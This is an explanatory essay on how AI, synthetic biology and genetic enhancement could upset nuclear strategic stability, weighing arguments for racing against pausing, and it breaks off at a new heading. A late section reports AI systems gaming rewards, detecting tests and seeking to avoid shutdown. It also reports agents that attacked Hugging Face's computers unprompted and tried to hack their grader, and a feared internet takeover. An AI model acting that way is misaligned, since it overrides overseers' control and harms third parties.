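# Technologies that could upset strategic stability, and the case for speeding them up or pausing them

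## What strategic stability is and how new technology can upset it

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have no strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up arms in response to each other. The idea grew out of the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which both sides had reason for restraint because each could destroy the other. New technology can upset this stability by changing what a state's forces or its rival's can do, which changes the state's incentives. Artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology (designing new or altered organisms) and genetic enhancement (selecting or altering human genes to raise abilities) could all shift the balance of power, though at very different speeds.

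Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability holds when no state gains by using nuclear weapons first, even during a confrontation. Arms race stability holds when no state needs to enlarge or improve its arsenal because a rival has done so. Both rest on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that trusts its second strike can wait out an alarm, but without that trust it has a reason to fire early and to buy more missiles. Stability is hard to manage because of the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, an American missile shield meant for North Korea could also stop the few Chinese missiles that would survive an American first strike, and China has to plan for that whatever Washington intends.

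Scholars disagree about how broadly to define strategic stability. On a broad definition, any pressure towards war counts. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, includes only crisis stability and arms race stability, and sets aside whether states are tempted to go to war at all. Crisis stability fails when a state escalates to nuclear use, either deliberately or because of false information or a breakdown in command. Arms race stability fails when rivals keep answering each other's deployments with their own, which costs money and can produce forces that make a first strike more tempting. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal roundtable on emerging technologies, also tie the term to nuclear escalation. Roberts (2021), in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*, a review of the literature, complains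 that authors often call a technology destabilising without explaining how, as if everyone agreed on what stability requires.

The choice of definition affects whether a real case counts as stable. Russia's war in Ukraine has featured hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks, which Trinkunas and Lin observe have so far not led to nuclear escalation. Crisis stability has therefore survived under the narrow definition, although stability in the broad sense failed in February 2022. Similarly, a technology that made one country far richer or more capable than its rivals without directly affecting nuclear weapons would not count as destabilizing under the narrow definition until a country moved to use nuclear weapons or began building more of them.

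### Invention and deployment

An invention does not upset stability until a state builds it in numbers and decides where to deploy it. Chyba notes that the British navy introduced the aircraft carrier in 1917 but long treated carriers as scouts for its battleships. Japan and the United States saw that carriers could change the nature of sea power, and deployed them accordingly.

Missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads, which both superpowers deployed during the Cold War, are more dangerous in silos than on submarines. Suppose each side keeps missiles with ten warheads apiece in silos whose locations the other knows. An attacker using two warheads per silo can destroy five missiles, carrying fifty warheads, with a single missile. Both sides know that whoever fires first gains a large advantage. If the same missiles are on submarines that the enemy cannot find, they cannot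 be targeted, and most of the temptation to strike first disappears. Chyba adds that the submarine version still carries some risk, since more warheads at sea can make an adversary fear an overwhelming first strike.

### Chyba's three tests

Chyba proposes to examine any new technology along three lines, each with its own set of questions.

A new technology's effect on stability depends heavily on whether it is a weapon or an enabling technology, meaning one that is not itself a weapon but improves many weapons and has many other uses. Inspectors who can count missiles would find it nearly impossible to count the uses of a general technique that much of industry has adopted. Technologies that are cheap and in commercial demand also spread faster, which may shrink the advantage of developing them first. Visibility matters because rivals will assume the worst about what they cannot see. A state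 cannot develop a credible missile defence without tests that its rivals will observe, but it can hide a cyberweapon or an advance in AI until it is used, and perhaps afterwards. Some technologies also develop faster than diplomats can negotiate.

**Deterrence and defence.** Here Chyba asks whether an attack with the technology could do enough damage to draw a nuclear response, and whether the victim could tell who was responsible. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous is harder to deter, and that expectation may be wrong. Innocent or limited uses can also look like preparation for a first strike. For example, a state that breaks into a rival's command network to gather intelligence can seem to be planning to disable it. Some defences reassure everybody, such as better disease surveillance, which Chyba gives as an example of a purely stabilising defence. Others, like the missile shield,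 reassure their owner but make a rival feel less secure.

**Crisis decisions.** A technology can make a crisis more dangerous by improving a first strike so much that the other side feels pressed to launch early, by shortening the time for a decision, or by making leaders' information less clear. Chyba also draws on normal accident theory, which holds that systems fail badly despite precautions when their parts interact in complicated ways and too fast for people to step in. As a worrying example, he cites a proposal by the American deterrence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued that new Russian weapons might leave the United States so little time that an AI-based system with predetermined responses would have to direct US strategic forces. The proposal is meant to preserve deterrence, but it appears to meet every condition for a normal accident.

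Going through the questions one by one guards against alarm at mere novelty. A warhead from an American submarine four thousand kilometres away already arrives within fourteen minutes of launch, and ballistic warheads re-enter the atmosphere at up to Mach 24. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which coast to their targets at more than five times the speed of sound, may therefore cut warning time less than their reputation suggests. If they do destabilise, Chyba suggests, it may instead be because they manoeuvre so well that the defender may not know until the last minutes whether they are heading for a conventional or a nuclear target. Going through the questions also exposes weak remedies. Launching spare early-warning satellites within hours would be too slow to help during a missile attack on the United States, which takes about thirty minutes.

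### AI, biology and enhancement under the tests

AI does badly on pace and diffusion because it is an enabling technology, commercial firms drive much of its development, and every major nuclear power is committed to it. Chyba, writing in 2020, also found it hard to imagine a workable inspection regime, and AI has moved much faster since. For deterrence, the main worry is that AI might help find and track hidden nuclear forces. In a crisis, it could strengthen or weaken stability. Trinkunas and Lin expect that it could help leaders tell real signals from noise, but they point out that there are almost no data on nuclear crises for a system to learn from, and that users of a new tool tend to swing between trusting it too little and too much.

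Synthetic biology is also an enabling technology, and its costs have fallen so fast that Chyba considers its spread among the major powers inevitable and formal arms control fanciful. Its main danger is to deterrence. A biological attack may be hard to trace, and the Obama administration cited advanced biological weapons as an important reason for not declaring that American nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack. An engineered pathogen might therefore start a nuclear war without threatening any nuclear forces. It should have much less effect on the time leaders have to assess a radar warning.

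Chyba does not apply his tests to genetic enhancement, but the answers are fairly easy to sketch. Enhancement involves no attack to trace and nothing that a rival could mistake for a first strike. Children whose parents selected or altered their genes would take about two decades to grow up and affect a laboratory or an army, which gives rivals time to copy, object or adapt. If enhancement upsets stability, it will do so by slowly shifting the balance of national power, which the narrow definition of strategic stability is least able to address.

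### What surveyed experts expect

Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) put comparable questions to 30 specialists in autumn 2021 for *Negative Multiplicity*, a report from a Hamburg peace research institute. The survey had 54 questions on each of twelve military technologies, and every expert scored at least five of the technologies. The experts first judged how mature each technology was in the United States, Russia and China, and how mature it would be in 2030 and 2040. They then scored, from zero to five, how much it could strengthen and how much it could weaken arms race stability, crisis stability and humanitarian principles, meaning the legal and moral limits on the conduct of war. An algorithm grouped technologies with similar scores. The table gives the harm the experts expected from each group.

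| Group | Technologies | Harm to arms race stability | Harm to crisis stability | Harm to humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic and non-kinetic warfare | AI for information warfare, anti-satellite, directed-energy and hypersonic weapons | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| Militarised AI | AI for weapons, for cyber operations, and for command and intelligence | Low to high | Medium | Low to medium |
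| Human enhancement | Physical and cognitive enhancement | Low | Medium | Medium to high |
| Militarised quantum technology | Code-breaking and encryption; command and intelligence | Low to medium | Low | Low |
| Weaponised biotechnology | Synthetic biology | Medium | Low to medium | High |

The experts rated anti-satellite weapons worst overall, and synthetic biology worst by a wide margin for humanitarian principles. They expected all twelve technologies to be ready for the battlefield in all three countries by 2040. They thought that AI in weapons, cyber operations and information warfare would weaken both kinds of stability, but that AI for command and intelligence would on balance strengthen both by giving leaders a clearer view.

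More surprisingly, synthetic biology and human enhancement also scored as strengthening crisis stability on balance. This is partly because the questionnaire's crisis questions covered disarming strikes, command networks, the quality of information, time to decide and the abilities of decision-makers. None asked whether an attack might provoke nuclear retaliation, which is the biological danger Chyba identifies. The human enhancement category included drugs, exoskeletons and brain implants as well as genes, so its scores are weak evidence about genetic enhancement alone.

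Favaro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They recruited their experts through professional networks, and all the experts worked in Western Europe or North America. The survey took place during a pandemic, which may have affected the answers on biology, and its end date of 2040 may have influenced when the experts expected the technologies to be ready. The answers on AI also predate the release of ChatGPT. The survey is best read as a careful record of what Western specialists feared in 2021.

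Specialists also contradict each other more than averages show. Roberts sorted the claims in the literature by whether they concern peacetime, crisis or war, and found opposing claims under several headings. For example, the literature includes claims that better targeting makes a first strike more attractive and that better means of survival make it less attractive. It also includes claims that mixing conventional and nuclear systems raises the risk of nuclear use and that a larger choice of non-nuclear responses lowers it. He also found that most of the attention is on war, less on crises and least on peacetime rivalry, even though peacetime is when a state would gain or lose a technological lead.

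### Why a fast shift in power can cause war

War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that agree on who would probably win should be able to divide the stakes accordingly and avoid fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to do so. One of his answers applies even when neither side has any secrets. If power is about to shift, the state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain after the shift.

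Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and each would suffer losses of 10 in a war, whoever wins. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning now, and both sides know that this will drop to 20%. Fighting now is worth 40 to the declining state (half of 100, less 10). After the shift, its rival would have an 80% chance of winning, so war would be worth 70 to the rival (80 less 10). The rival would then accept no less than 70, which leaves at most 30 for the declining state. The rival may promise 40 today, but once it is strong it would do better to fight than to keep that promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it attacks now, even though an enforceable division that gave each side more than 40 would have left both better off.

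The general rule follows from the same steps. If the prize is V and the declining state's chance of winning falls from p to q, war now is worth pV minus its own cost, while the most its rival will later concede is qV plus the rival's cost. Peace fails when

(p − q) × V > the two costs of war added together.

In the example, the shift is worth 30 and the costs total 20. If the declining state's chance of winning had fallen only to 35%, the shift would be worth 15. War after the shift would then be worth 55 to the rival, so it could concede up to 45, which is more than the 40 the declining state can get by fighting now. Peace would be possible but not guaranteed. A rival that drove the hardest possible bargain would offer only 25, which is what the declining state would get by fighting late. The declining state would accept that offer rather than fight, and because it can foresee this, it may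 still prefer war now. In Fearon's own model the stronger state does bargain this hard, and he remarks that preventive war would be unnecessary if the declining state could commit itself to fight later rather than give way.

Compensation handed over beforehand can close the gap. In the case where the chance falls to 20%, the rising state would gain by handing over something worth a little more than 10 in advance, provided that it later concedes the full 30 and cannot take the transfer back. If it means to bargain hard later, it must hand over more than 30 now. Even then it would be left with nearly 60, compared with the 40 it could expect from an immediate war. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as a transfer of this kind, in which a power that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains so that they would have less reason to attack it. It is less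 clear that a state could hand over part of a lead in AI this way, because giving away copies of software and know-how does not weaken the giver as losing a province does.

Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism operates in many other cases, including civil wars and coups. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains after each side has received what it could get by fighting. In the example, the rising state's amount grows by 30, from 40 to 70, which exceeds the surplus of 100 − 40 − 40 = 20. Speed matters as well as size, because a large change that arrives in small steps gives the two sides time to adjust the terms at every step.

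This differs from the security dilemma, in which states arm and attack because they cannot be sure of each other's intentions. Here the two sides understand each other perfectly, but the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than any later attack. Germany before 1914 partly fits this account. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to stay moderate in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon notes that German leaders also seem to have hoped, at the start of the crisis, that Russia would back down. Fear of decline made them more willing to risk war, but it is hard to argue that it caused the war by itself.

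New technology can also lead to war when the two sides disagree about what it can do. Slantchev (2014) shows in *Rationalist Theories of War* that war follows when the extent of the disagreement, multiplied by the difference the technology would make, exceeds the joint costs. If the prize is still 100 and the costs 10 each, consider a new weapon that gives its owner an 80% chance of victory if it works and 30% if it does not. The owner is 80% sure that it works, but its rival is only 20% sure. The disagreement of 60 percentage points, multiplied by the 50 that a working weapon would add to the owner's expected winnings, is 30, which again exceeds the joint costs of 20. After costs, the two sides' expected gains from fighting add up to 110, more than the prize itself. Talks may not resolve the disagreement, because demonstrating the weapon would let the rival prepare a counter. Japan had a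 similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. It knew far more than Russia did about the quality of its army, but it could not explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan.

These models treat states as unitary and calculating, and Trinkunas and Lin doubt that leaders under extreme time pressure behave that way. The models still show how nuclear weapons discourage preventive attack. If each side would lose 50 or more in a war over the prize of 100, no shift in the odds, however large, can exceed their joint losses, so preventive attack is never worthwhile. Second-strike capability keeps those losses high. A technology that threatened it would be doubly dangerous because it would shift the odds and reduce its owner's losses from war. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a state close to building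 superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the essay, there is a significant risk that rivals would attack before the work was finished.

### The choices in dispute

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about policy. Some want to speed up development so that their own state, or one they trust, is the one that gains power. This makes the shift no smaller, and the rival may attack before it is complete. Others want to slow development down, or pause it for a set time or until stated conditions are met. A slower shift is easier to bargain over, but a state that holds back needs a way to check that its rivals do the same. A more confrontational proposal is deterrence, in which rivals would threaten to sabotage any project aimed at dominance. This turns the preventive attack into a standing threat, in the hope that nobody has to carry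 it out. The remaining option is to steer development by speeding up protective technologies, such as disease surveillance, and delaying dangerous ones.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. If a lead in AI could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all rivals, it would change the strategic calculation enormously, and the case for acting early is strong. But if power shifts slowly and nuclear retaliation stays credible, rivals may be able to renegotiate as they go, as they have with most new weapons.

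## The case for speeding up

People want faster development for different reasons, and someone can accept one and reject the rest. The most common is that a rival will build the technology anyway, so a trusted state should build it first. Another is that new technology endangers stability mainly in the hands of states that want to overturn the existing order, so the states defending that order should stay ahead. Others worry most about the uncertain years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans, and want to get through those years quickly.

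### Building it before a rival does

*The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) is the best-known version of the argument for leading. It is a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He assumes that China will compete in earnest once its leaders see what is at stake. He estimated that Huawei's AI chip offered a third to a half of the performance for the money of an equivalent chip from Nvidia, the leading American designer. The handicap is smaller than this suggests, because manufacturing makes up less than a fifth of what Nvidia charges, and chips are only 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. It lacked the best algorithms, but he thought it could easily steal them from poorly guarded American labs.

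Aschenbrenner's next premise is that the leader would gain overwhelming power. He compares this advantage to the one in the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, because it would put billions of automated scientists to work on weapons. He expects the advantage to extend even to nuclear forces, since better sensors could find submarines, and tiny drones could disable missile launchers. Other specialists dispute both how large a lead could become and whether it could cancel nuclear deterrence.

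It also matters who leads. A dictator with perfectly obedient robot police and soldiers would no longer have to fear coups or revolts, so his rule could become permanent. Aschenbrenner wants a world that can still find and correct its mistakes because, he says, he does not know what the right values are. His argument therefore does not depend on American values being correct.

Finally, he thinks a lead would make AI development safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its systems, while a country two months ahead would not dare to. He considers a treaty before that point unworkable because, if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that cheated could win outright. Cheating mattered less under the arms control agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with so many thousands of warheads that secretly building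 more would have gained it little. He would instead offer China a deal once an American victory was clear, promising non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

This deal faces Fearon's commitment problem. If the declining state's chance of winning in the earlier example were about to fall from 50% to zero, fighting now would still be worth 40 of the 100 at stake. After the shift, the leader would never have to concede more than 10, the amount it would lose by fighting, and would concede nothing if it could win without losses, as Aschenbrenner expects. China would have to trust the United States to honour a bargain worth more than 40 when nothing could compel it to. Nuclear weapons make the losses from all-out war far greater than in the example, but an attack on data centres might bring much smaller losses. Aschenbrenner himself expects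 a strong incentive to disable a rival's computers before the rival's lead becomes permanent.

The argument also requires that the winner can control what it builds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the premise that separates people who expect a race to have a winner from people who expect humanity to lose control. Aschenbrenner takes the danger seriously, and a long lead would help with it. But he also holds that a lead of months can be decisive, and if so, a government with an eight-month lead will be very reluctant to spend six of those months on safety. Amadori and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the winning state would stay internally stable, so a country that was the safer leader at the start might not remain one.

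The argument for racing a rival to a technology fails if the rival would not otherwise build it, because racing then creates the danger it is meant to prevent. The argument can still hold if the technology would not give the winner a decisive advantage, but a smaller advantage justifies only much smaller risks.

### The argument in American policy

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a race to AGI its first recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Congress would give the government broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which requires manufacturers to fill those orders first.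 The Commission defined AGI as systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

All 12 commissioners approved the report. The recommendation sets out a goal and how to reach it, but does not explain why being first would bring a lasting advantage or how the winner would keep control. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and geopolitics, objected on the day the report came out that the evidence for a race was "threadbare". But the proposal suited the mood in Washington, where, according to Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), both parties broadly wanted to outcompete China and neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much.

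The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that the United States must keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The government's web page for the plan gives a more modest reason for competing, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or a final winner, so it avoids Aschenbrenner's most disputed premises. It also justifies less risk, because a country that comes second in such a contest loses income and influence but keeps its independence. Avoiding that loss is a poor reason to accept a higher risk of war or of losing control of AI.

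The race has also become an argument against regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, identifies three premises behind this argument: that a lead lasts, that safety rules substantially slow developers, and that the time saved is worth more to national security than the protection given up. He rejects all three, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. His case against the second premise is weaker, because much of the research on whether regulation holds back innovation concerns environmental rules.

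Someone can believe in leading on AI without accepting any of this. Aschenbrenner wants far stricter security in the labs and is willing to slow down at dangerous moments. The Action Plan combines speed with support for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, as Arnold & Porter's summary for companies, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), notes.

### Slowing the rival down

A state can also widen its lead by slowing its rival. The United States does this mainly through export controls on advanced chips, which developers need in huge numbers to train and run the strongest models. In its 2024 report, the Commission recommended more experts and agents to enforce the controls, and a task force to find more ways to limit China's access to dangerous technologies.

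The Action Plan combined tighter controls with a push to sell American AI abroad. PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* describes a proposal for chips that can verify their own location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. Countries that joined an American AI alliance could buy the full range of US hardware, models and software. The administration reasoned that if it refused to sell to them, they would buy from America's rivals.

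Someone who opposes racing can still support export controls, because a government could hold back China's chip supply and spend the extra time on safety instead of faster development at home. The controls' effect on stability depends on which side is gaining power. If China is catching up, they slow the shift in power and leave more time to bargain. If the United States is pulling away, they make the shift larger and give China more reason to act before it is complete.

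By autumn 2026 there was evidence that the controls worked but had gaps. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devotes a chapter to China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to finished models. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, the Commission found that China still had far less computing power than the United States, mainly because of American export limits. But Chinese companies had gained remote access to Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, and in November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this.

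Chinese developers had less computing power, but their models were not far behind. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly because they performed nearly as well as the best. It attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The report also recommends penalties for such copying, which gave the committee some reason to emphasise it. If much of the progress did come from copying, that weakens the case for racing as well as the case for relying on chips. Each American advance would give China something new to copy, and China might not make the same advances anyway if the United States went more slowly.

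The strategy also needs governments that will accept its drawbacks for years. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* have turned out, Dubach finds that commercial deals and looser export controls diverged from the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

### Keeping the edge away from states that want change

Matthew Kroenig, a scholar of nuclear strategy at Georgetown University, makes a case for staying ahead that does not depend on AGI. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021), he criticises the common view that technology threatens stability by making nuclear forces vulnerable, so that a state has to use them or lose them. He argues that such a state has other choices besides firing first or waiting for a disarming attack, and that starting a nuclear war is the riskiest choice. He also objects that analysts treat nuclear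 powers as interchangeable, when states mostly use new technology to pursue aims they already have.

The United States and its allies benefit from the existing order, so Kroenig expects them to use new weapons to deter attacks on it. Russia and China want to change the order, and both have territorial disputes with their neighbours. If drones, cyberweapons and better air defences allowed China to seize Taiwan quickly and then keep American forces away, China's leaders might be tempted to try. The United States would then have to either abandon Taiwan or fight a conventional war with China that could turn nuclear. Because new weapons could lead to a nuclear crisis in this way without threatening any nuclear forces, Kroenig counts any technology that shifts the local military balance in Eastern Europe or Asia as a possible threat to strategic stability.

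He concludes that democracies should invest more to keep their technological edge, deny military technology to Russia and China, and use arms control to preserve the present distribution of power.

Kroenig's historical evidence is suggestive at best. In the data he cites, the Soviet Union started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents, but that is the record of one state. He also notes that the United States did not attack Russia or China when it was far stronger than both after the Cold War. But both had nuclear weapons, so deterrence would explain American restraint just as well as satisfaction with the existing order does. Kroenig also says that more power can bring more ambition, and he gives no reason why this would apply only to states that are already dissatisfied.

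A bigger difficulty is that Kroenig, following Fearon, lists rapid shifts in power among the causes of war but applies this only to shifts that favour Russia or China. A sudden gain for the United States could equally give them a reason to fight before they fell further behind. Kroenig finds it extremely hard to imagine an American attack on either country, but both have to plan for one. He does cite research that associates unequal balances of power with peace and equal ones with conflict. If that is right, a settled American superiority may be quite safe, but a rapid shift towards it may still be dangerous.

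Kroenig's argument therefore holds only if he has correctly identified which states want change, and if their rivals can keep an advantage without frightening those states into acting. It does not depend on superintelligence, a decisive advantage or any view about controlling AI. It supports developing technology fast enough to preserve the balance, a much more limited aim than unchallenged dominance.

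### Getting through the uncertain years

In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), political scientist Sarah Kreps is less concerned with who leads. She argues that crises escalate mainly because states misread each other's abilities, intentions and limits. The worst time for such mistakes is the period before AGI, when states expect a transformative technology but don't know how close their rivals are to it. She compares this to the early nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period, and visible development would give rivals fewer reasons to assume the worst.

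Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how sanctions would affect an economy, what effects a blockade would have at home, or how a clash between proxies might spread. She imagines countries running separate systems under shared rules for testing and reporting, so that rivals start from similar forecasts even when their aims conflict.

She assumes a moderate level of transparency, in which the main governments and companies can observe test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress, but the designs stay private. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, with less capable systems arriving sooner.

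If progress is secret, the argument for speed largely fails. Suppose each side learns of the other's advances six months late and progress is steady. The hidden work is then about 2.5% of the remaining work if AGI is 20 years away, but about 17% if it is three years away. Speeding up shortens the dangerous period, but it increases what each side cannot see by the same factor. Only more transparency, which shortens the delay, reduces the uncertainty at every moment, and it would help at a slow pace too. Kreps admits that states face a prisoner's dilemma, since one that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. She suggests small, verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power and energy use.

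A much shorter timeline also weakens her case for speeding up. Miles Brundage, who argues in the same collection that speed is the danger, expects AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, there is no long period of uncertainty to cut short and little time to agree on shared simulations or reporting rules, though her case for making progress visible still holds.

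Visibility can prevent wars caused by misjudgement, but not all wars. In Slantchev's example of a disputed new weapon, published tests that halved the disagreement to 30 percentage points would reduce the value of that disagreement to 15. This is less than the joint war costs of 20, so a peaceful bargain would become possible. But Fearon's declining state attacks even though it knows how its position will change, and showing it how quickly it is falling behind could make it more likely to attack. Kreps's argument therefore requires that misjudgement be the main danger and that AGI end the uncertainty, which it might not do if one side went straight on to superintelligence. Her argument does not depend on which country wins.

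In practice, Kreps's approach conflicts with the argument for leading. Aschenbrenner wants to lock down American labs so that China cannot steal their work, while Kreps wants rivals to see enough of it to judge it accurately. She welcomes the Action Plan's support for open-weight models because outsiders can examine them, but a rival can also run and adapt them. Even open models may reveal less than she hopes, since Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, according to the House Homeland Security Committee report.

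## The case for slowing down or pausing

Most people who want AI development to slow down agree with Aschenbrenner that the technology could decide the balance of power. But they doubt that the first country to build it can control it. Their proposals range from a ban on superintelligence to more time for safety work on each new model.

### Four proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing it. The next month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a draft international agreement to halt progress towards it. In July 2026 a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the tools to pace development deliberately. That September *We Must Pace the Frontier*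 (Amodei, 2026), by the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the improvement of the most capable models so that safety work could keep up.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Not specified |
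| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs, and research leading towards superintelligence | Until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing by itself | No set period | Whoever later uses the tools |
| Amodei's plan | Nothing outright, but companies would spend longer making models safe and accept limits on the rate of progress | Ideally long enough to gain a year or two | Anthropic alone for the first step, then other companies and democratic governments, then China |

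The Statement's ban could last a few years or be permanent, because its conditions have no deadline. MIRI's draft agreement is much more detailed, and it also leaves present uses of AI alone. Under it, governments would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, track advanced chips to check compliance, and outlaw the most dangerous research. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

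Amodei's first step is to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, which Anthropic has promised to do even if its rivals don't. His second is for companies in democracies to agree on limits. They would need the government's help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. The third is to approach China, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

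In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks careful companies can build it safely. He instead wants laws that slow development and prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this is far too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), he calls even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

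### Three ways to lose by racing

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country that races could be overtaken by its rival, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new, and winning the race does not protect a country from it.

Only one side can win a race to superintelligence, and it may not be the side that started it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, because they see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. An American crash programme might therefore cause China to start racing.

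Part of the evidence is that American companies have had commercial reasons to talk about a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. This shows that companies found it useful to talk about a race, but there could still be one. The article also isn't independent support, because Rendall and colleagues rely heavily on the same group of researchers. China did set a goal in 2017 of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Beijing can pursue that goal without believing in superintelligence, but it could quickly change its mind if the United States appeared close to building it.

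**Provoking a war.** A race gives governments a reason to automate military decisions, perhaps even nuclear ones, to avoid being slower than the enemy. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems provoke each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading made the American stock market plunge within minutes. AI is also hard to count or measure, so two governments could each believe they are ahead.

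Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that a state would deliberately launch a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state would be extremely dangerous. But they think a government might take that risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

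One reason to slow or pause AI development is that people could lose control of AI systems. Developers train these systems partly by rewarding them for results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training does not show why a system behaves well, and some systems can already tell when they are being tested. A system with almost any goal would also have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043 at 50% or more. This is not an estimate of the chance of disaster, because such a system might fail to gain power.

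In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The other is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet by infecting huge numbers of computers, though this is his own guess and not a measured trend.

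Racing makes all this harder because it takes time and money from safety research and encourages secrecy. The risk also grows with the number of competitors. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one of them makes that mistake is about 40%.

The three risks also compound. Suppose a country has a 90% chance of avoiding war, then a 70% chance of finishing first, and then an 80% chance of keeping control of what it builds. Its chance of a good outcome is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, even though it is likely to succeed at each stage. The numbers are invented, and the example does not show that holding back is better. A country that stays out of the race might still be overtaken, and its rival might lose control of what it builds.

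Rendall and colleagues are much more confident that racing is a mistake than that a moratorium would work. They doubt that states would accept enough monitoring, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in shared safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of its weapons. The same reasoning applies to AI, although some safety research may also help a rival build more capable systems.

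### Corner-cutting under competition

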